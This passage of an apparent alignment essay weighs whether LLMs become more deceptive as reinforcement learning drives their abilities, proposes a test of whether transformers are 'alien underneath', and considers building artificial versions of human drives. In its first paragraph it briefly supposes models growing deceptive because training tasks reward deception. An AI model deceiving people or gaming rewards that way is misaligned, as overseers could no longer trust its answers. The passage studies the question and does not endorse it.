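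LLM developers are already running a less controlled version of this experiment. If models stay as honest as they are now while reinforcement learning accounts for more of their ability, Byrnes's worry about LLMs will look exaggerated. A steady rise in deception, even after developers fix the tasks that reward it, would support him.

A commenter on Max H's essay proposed a way to test whether LLMs are alien underneath. Researchers would convert the same unfamiliar sequence into sounds for a person and tokens for an untrained transformer, then check whether the parts that surprised the person were also the parts the transformer predicted badly. Max H would still want to see the mechanisms, since the results could match for different reasons.

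The best evidence that brain-like AI could be easier to align would be a working artificial copy of human drives. If neuroscientists identified the signals behind compassion, and an artificial learner with equivalent rewards came to care about people even when it gained nothing from it, engineers would have a design to build on.
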